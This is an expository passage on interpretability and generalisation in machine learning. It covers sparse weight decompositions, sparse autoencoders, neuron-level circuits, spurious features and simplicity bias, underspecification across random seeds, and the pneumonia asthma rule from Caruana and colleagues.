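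In a dense model, a large weight may have no useful role. Turner and colleagues showed this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model in terms of virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one token or feature on another feature or on the output. Thousands of tokens and features share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

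Three evenly spaced unit vectors in a plane have pairwise dot products of −0.5. If each vector stands for a concept, a virtual weight of −0.5 links every pair, even if the concepts are unrelated. Turner and colleagues call links through the residual stream interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

In their transformer, the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, a pair that never occurs in the training text. Other paths usually override this weight, and whenever it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse. An analyst who read the largest weights first would therefore start with a harmful connection.

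Turner and colleagues ranked virtual weights by their estimated effect on the model's output. Deleting the bottom 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But rewriting the model had increased the number of weights to about 331 million, so deleting 85% still left about 50 million, 17 times the original number of parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped the model on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that removing interference alone won't give a sparse description of the whole model, but that a different choice of features might.

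Weight-sparse training limits this kind of interference directly. Two neurons have a virtual weight between them only if one writes to a channel that the other reads. If each uses 4 of 2,048 channels, chosen at random, the chance that they share any is below 1%.

### Sparse factors of a trained model

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary dense model and replaces a weight matrix W with a product AB of two sparse matrices. This creates a new set of units between A and B, each connected to a limited number of inputs and outputs. An analyst can rank and ablate these units like the nodes of any other circuit.

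Finding the best A and B with a fixed number of nonzero entries is NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use a heuristic that improves A and B in turn. The method guarantees the number of nonzero entries but not how close AB will be to W, so the error has to be measured.

They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving about 26.8 million nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90, and further training of those weights lowered it to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with Gao and colleagues' approach and the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training. The smaller figure excludes the text used to train GPT-2, so the decomposition saves data only for someone who already has a dense model.

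On two of four tasks, the two methods gave circuits of similar size and quality. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary for the task. This is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' method because only about 68% of the weights in this comparison were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' work. Yan and colleagues had also switched off the activation sparsity that the original models used.

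A further experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that sparsity itself helps keep circuits small. They factored one matrix exactly into two dense matrices. Circuits built from these dense factors needed more edges than circuits built from the sparse factors to have the same effect on the task.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to describe the first network's activations. It converts a list of activations x into a list of codes z, usually longer and mostly zero, and reconstructs x as Dz. The columns of D are the features, and together they form the dictionary. A common version minimises the average of

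‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = max(0, Wx + b)

The columns of D have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the columns. The penalty is the same as the lasso's, but the lasso starts with known variables. An autoencoder has to learn them as well, which makes the problem non-convex. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest codes.

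A recovery guarantee would let analysts treat the learned features as the ones the model uses. Suppose each x is a weighted sum of at most s true features, which are the columns of D. If D is known and any 2s of its columns are linearly independent, each x has only one code z with at most s nonzero entries. A second such code z′ would give D(z − z′) = 0, which is impossible because z − z′ has at most 2s nonzero entries. Classical results in dictionary learning extend this argument to an unknown D. The data then determine its columns, up to order and scale, if they contain enough combinations of features in varying strengths.

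Without that variety, an autoencoder can learn the wrong features. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with four features at right angles to each other (red, blue, square and circle), and each shape activates one colour and one form with strength 1. The true codes have an ℓ1 norm of 2. An autoencoder could instead learn the features "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". Each shape then needs a single code of √2, or about 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The objective is therefore lower for the wrong dictionary, and more examples of the same kind won't change that.

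Recent theorems have similar conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features are identifiable, even when their number is unknown, if each data point contains only a limited number of them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the autoencoder fully recovers the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature. With less sparsity, it can shrink features or lose them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two trained autoencoders must have nearly the same dictionary and codes. One condition is that the codes must be the least-squares solution for the active features. The ℓ1 penalty works against this because it shrinks the codes, as the lasso shrinks coefficients.

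Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can learn different features from the same activations. Those autoencoders therefore don't meet any set of conditions that would guarantee a unique dictionary. In the same year, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still found features that looked plausible. A random network's activations depend on the words in its input, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to certain words even though the network has learned nothing. A feature with a sensible label may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute.

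*Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds sparse activations into the model itself by letting only the most active neurons in a layer pass on their values. An automated test measured how well interpretations of 100 neurons predicted when those neurons were active, where guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, a dense model of the same width scored 0.667, and a dense model with the same loss scored 0.605. As with weight sparsity, the limit on active neurons holds by construction, but the test was needed to find out whether it made the neurons easier to interpret.

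### Neurons as a sparse basis

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders partly because they believed that circuits made of ordinary neurons would be much larger. Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have".

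Earlier comparisons used the output of each feed-forward layer, after a matrix has mixed the neurons' values together. Arora and colleagues used the values before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between the two verb forms almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the neurons.

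Arora and colleagues ranked neurons individually and kept the highest-ranked ones. This gives less opportunity to create a new mechanism than searching over combinations of nodes does, though they also used mean ablation to judge the result. The main evidence comes from four sentence templates about grammar, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the finding as being about subject-verb agreement. Finding a circuit of 200 neurons also doesn't mean that a person understands each of them.

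Arora and colleagues also had some success in interpreting what neurons compute. When Llama was given a city and had to name the capital of its state, they found small groups of neurons that computed the state, and they could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' values. Llama's training didn't force its weights to be zero, so the small circuits they found on these tasks came without a structural guarantee.

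## From a known solution to behaviour on new inputs

Suppose a dataset has two training examples, (1, 2) with label +1 and (−1, −2) with label −1. Only the first feature has a real connection to the label, but the sign of the second happens to match the label in both examples. The unique max-margin solution is w = (0.2, 0.4) with b = 0. A new input, (1, −2), should get the label +1, but its score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier incorrectly labels it −1.

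The guarantee held, and anyone with the two examples could have calculated this and every other score before training. The classifier makes an error whenever x₂ has the opposite sign to x₁ and more than half the magnitude of x₁. These are errors only if the first feature determines the correct label. If the second feature did, −1 would be the right label for (1, −2), even though the data, the theorem and the weights would be the same.

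The result also depends on the units. If someone records the second feature in units four times as large, the examples become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and the weights become (0.8, 0.4). The new input becomes (1, −0.5) and scores 0.6, so it is now classified correctly. A max-margin classifier relies most on the feature that puts the most distance between the classes, regardless of what that feature represents.

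### Why a reliable feature is not enough

With only two examples, the data could not separate the reliable feature from the misleading one. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the more puzzling case in which the data can separate them. They illustrate it with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels, where most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape is enough to classify every photograph, and a few photographs break the background pattern, yet trained classifiers still rely on the background.

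The obvious model doesn't reproduce this failure. Let x₁ be the shape, which always equals the label, and let x₂ be the background, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If the training data contain all four combinations, the max-margin weights are (1, 0), and the classifier ignores the background. This is true even if only one photograph in a thousand breaks the pattern, because the margin depends on which points are in the data, not on how many copies of each there are.

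Nagarajan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that real examples vary in difficulty, and a large group of photographs is likely to include harder cases than a small one. Suppose the hardest cow on grass is at (0.5, 1) and the hardest of the few cows on sand is at (5, −1), with the camels as mirror images. A classifier that uses only the shape needs weights of (2, 0) and has a margin of 0.5. The max-margin classifier has weights of (0.4, 0.8) and a margin of about 1.12. Using the background increases the margin for the many cows on grass, and the cows on sand are still classified correctly because their shapes are obvious. A new cow on sand with a less obvious shape, at (0.5, −1), scores −0.6 and is misclassified as a camel.

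They also proved bounds on how much a linear classifier will rely on the misleading feature. Let r be the norm of the weights that the reliable features need for the small group alone, divided by the norm they need for all the data. If the misleading feature is always +1 or −1, and is independent of the reliable features within each class, its weight in the max-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ weight ≤ 1/r − 1

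With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the score of a correctly classified example by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example on the edge of the margin. With r = 0.95, the weight is at most about 0.05. For values of r in between, the bounds can be uninformative. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the norm that the reliable features needed grew with the number of examples, as the explanation requires. Nagarajan and colleagues assume this growth without proving it.

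Their other explanation concerns training time. In the data with four combinations, suppose the background agrees with the label in 90% of examples. If we train with gradient flow and the exponential loss, starting from zero, the weight on the background rises to ½ log 9, or about 1.1, and stays there. The weight on the shape keeps growing logarithmically, so the weights are about (6.4, 1.1) at time 1,000 and (13.3, 1.1) at time 1,000,000. The direction of the weights approaches one that ignores the background, but doesn't reach it in finite time. If we stop training at time 1,000, a background six times as strong as any in the training data could still change the decision.

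Nagarajan and colleagues looked for this effect in neural networks by making two versions of each dataset. The first contained every image twice, once with a misleading feature that matched the label and once with one that didn't. The second repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the second version relied more on the misleading feature than those trained on the first, both for digits and for small colour photographs.

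### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In the cow example, the misleading feature at least widened the margin. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found networks that relied on one feature even though using more would have been safer. They call this simplicity bias and measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary based on it needs.

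One of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets has 50 features, any one of which is enough to determine the label. One feature is simple, in that a single cut-off separates the classes, while the other 49 are complex and need four cut-offs each, because the classes alternate across five bands. After training a network, they randomised some of the features and measured how well it still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where a score of 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing. Randomising the simple feature lowered the score from 1 to 0.5, but randomising all 49 complex features left it at 1 and barely changed the network's outputs. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When the simple feature was removed before training, the networks learned the complex ones perfectly, so the networks had enough capacity and data to learn them.

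The same thing happened with images of a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could get 95.4% right from the photographs alone. Preferring simple features can also lower ordinary test accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and each complex feature did so 100% of the time. The networks used the simple feature and got about 95% of test cases right.

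Shah and colleagues tried two common remedies. One was averaging several networks, and the other was adversarial training, in which the training inputs include small changes chosen to cause errors. Both made the predictions somewhat more robust, but the networks still ignored the complex features.

These networks end up with boundaries much closer to the data than necessary, which is consistent with the theorems about margins because those theorems concern normalised margin rather than distance to the boundary. A network's normalised margin depends on the weights of every layer, so unlike a linear classifier's margin, it can be large even when inputs lie close to the boundary. An analyst who knows only that gradient descent favours large margins therefore can't tell how much an input has to change before the decision does.

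Shah and colleagues built their datasets to have features of very different complexity, and they conjecture that their results extend to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because it is hard to define a feature in other data. They define simplicity bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

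### A proof of both accuracy and fragility

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved what margin maximisation implies for new inputs when two-layer ReLU networks are trained on one family of datasets. The data come from k clusters in d dimensions. Examples in the same cluster share a label, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles.

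Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every KKT point of the margin problem, whatever its margin, classifies almost all new examples correctly. The theorem requires at least k(ln d)² training examples, or about 8,500 for k = 100 clusters in d = 10,000 dimensions. Apart from the logarithmic factor, this is the minimum, since no method can learn about a cluster without an example from it. The result applies to networks of any width and any starting point, as long as training makes the loss small enough.

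They also proved that all these networks are easy to attack. If both labels are common among the clusters, there is a single vector z, no longer than a constant times √(d/k), that changes the decision on almost every new example when subtracted from the positive ones or added to the negative ones. This vector is a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by the sign of its label. Someone who knew the centres could therefore find the attack direction without seeing the network.

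A linear classifier shows why so small a change is enough. Suppose the data form 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with centres of length 100 that are exactly perpendicular to each other. If we multiply each centre by its label, +1 or −1, add the results and divide by 10,000, we get weights that give every centre a score equal to its label. These weights have a norm of 0.1, so each centre is only 10 away from the boundary, although the centres are about 141 away from each other. The attack moves an input by 1 unit along each of the 100 centre directions, and the small effects on the score add up.

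A network can avoid this by using a separate hidden unit for each cluster, active only near its centre. A small step in the other 99 directions then has no effect. In Frei and colleagues' construction, an input at a centre has to move by 50 before its score reaches zero. Such a network is accurate and robust, but training doesn't lead to it. The KKT networks are sensitive to all the directions at once, much like the linear classifier. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is also accurate and robust, so the data don't make a fragile model unavoidable.

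This result goes further than most theorems about training because it connects the training procedure to errors on particular inputs. However, it assumes a lot about the data, including that the clusters are few enough and far enough apart and that no labels are wrong. Gronich and Vardi's 2026 results narrow its scope further, because Adam often favours a different margin from the Euclidean one. The proof by Frei and colleagues analyses KKT points for the Euclidean norm, so it doesn't automatically apply to networks trained with Adam.

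### Fifty networks with the same test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network 30 times, changing only the seed and how they set the starting weights for fine-tuning. They tested all the networks on standard test images, on versions of those images with strong artificial distortions, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

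| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On the standard images the networks were almost equally accurate, but on pixelated ones two ResNets could easily differ by several percentage points. Accuracy on the standard images poorly predicted which network would do better on the distorted ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found similar variation in models for medical images and text. Language models fine-tuned to judge how similar two sentences are had nearly the same accuracy but differed widely in how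 closely their scores followed the share of women in each occupation.

A uniqueness guarantee would have removed the variation between seeds, but the one remaining model could still have been a bad one. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model to illustrate this. In it, β is the rate at which infected people infect others and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. If that is 0.2 a day, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 fit the early data equally well. Under the first pair, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and under the second about 48%.

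We could make the answer unique by adding a very small ridge penalty on the two rates, β and 1/D, and requiring that neither be negative. The solution is then β = 0.2 and 1/D = 0, so nobody ever recovers and the whole population ends up infected. Every analyst would get this same absurd forecast. We need information from outside the case numbers, such as how long patients stay infectious.

The arbitrary choice may also come before the part of training that the guarantee covers. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network whose first layer has fixed random weights and whose second layer takes the smallest weights that fit the data. Given the first layer, this solution is unique. Two such networks with different first layers have the same error on ordinary data. But for each network there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's.

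A person can also make the choice. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants are near-duplicates, so analysts usually keep one from each group, and the models differed only in which variants they used. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health database. Their errors varied much more on the other participants, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. The models whose variants were chosen by a standard rule did no better than the rest on the non-British participants.

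Uniqueness is still useful in practice, because a stress test of one model then applies to every model fitted to the same data with the same settings. But fixing the seed and the software would achieve much the same. When 50 networks trained with different seeds disagree about pixelated images, an analyst can also tell that the training data don't determine how to handle them. With a unique solution, the analyst doesn't see this disagreement, even though the data are no more informative.

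### The asthma rule

Sometimes the data do determine the answer, but the answer is dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, scoring 0.86 on one dataset on the ranking measure described above, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

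Another team on the project was training a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk. Lipton uses the case as an example of a model whose deployment changes the conditions it depends on.

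According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the project by one of the researchers, the researchers were the first to question the rule, which they could do without medical training. They raised it at the next project meeting, where the doctors explained that it was probably a true pattern and how it could have arisen. Both steps were possible because the rule was written in words that everyone at the meeting understood. People often tell the story differently, with the doctors catching an error.

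No proof about training would have revealed the problem. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, learned the same pattern. A certificate that its weights were optimal would have been correct, because a model that treats asthma as protective does fit these records better. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, and training on more records would only have strengthened it. Retraining with other seeds wouldn't have helped either. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases like this, where the training data conflict with the intended use, from underspecification, where the data don't determine which model to choose.

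With logistic regression, the researchers could correct the fault by changing one weight from negative to positive or zero. Caruana and colleagues assume that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they list ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But the researchers decided against using the networks because they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received more aggressive care.

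Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and random forests on these data, and people could read each curve as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained this too.

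Even when a model is readable, whether a pattern in it is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under existing care. It needs repair only if someone wants to use it to decide what care patients get.

### Designing data against a known bias

There is a good argument that theorems about training do help with such failures, because if we know which solution an algorithm selects, we can predict which misleading features the model will use and change the data to prevent this. In the example with two training points, adding the input (1, −2) with its correct label, +1, changes the unique solution to w = (1, 0) with b = 0. The margin shrinks from about 2.24 to 1, and the classifier no longer uses the misleading feature. We can work this out before training,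 and the theorem ensures that the result won't depend on the seed.

Nagarajan and colleagues did something similar with real networks. They trained the networks on balanced datasets, in which every image appears with both values of the misleading feature. This removes both of the causes they had identified, and the resulting networks were less vulnerable to changes in that feature. For linear models, they also proved that when both causes are absent, a reliable feature is enough and training doesn't rely on the misleading one. Removing these two causes is a specific target for an analyst collecting or editing data, and is more useful than general advice to make the data diverse.

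But the researchers had added the misleading feature themselves, so they knew which one to balance. Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to identify such a feature. They tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no relation between the tint and the animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a link between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which isn't visible in the photographs. Checking whether the tint predicted the animal would not have revealed this link.

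*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities (2022)* finds that simplicity bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for the network than another's. Equal numbers of photographs from two groups therefore don't ensure equal accuracy.

Studying a finished model can also help people foresee its failures. Gao and colleagues predicted in 2025 that their network would miscount brackets in long lists, but they based this on a circuit they had studied in the trained network, not on a theorem about training.

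For the pneumonia data, the ideal remedy would be records in which asthmatic patients received the same care as everyone else, but a hospital can't ethically create them by withholding intensive care from people who need it. As Caruana and colleagues point out, medical models usually have to learn from the data that exist. Even with a theorem that describes exactly how a model will use those data, someone has to learn from the hospital that asthmatic patients went straight to intensive care.
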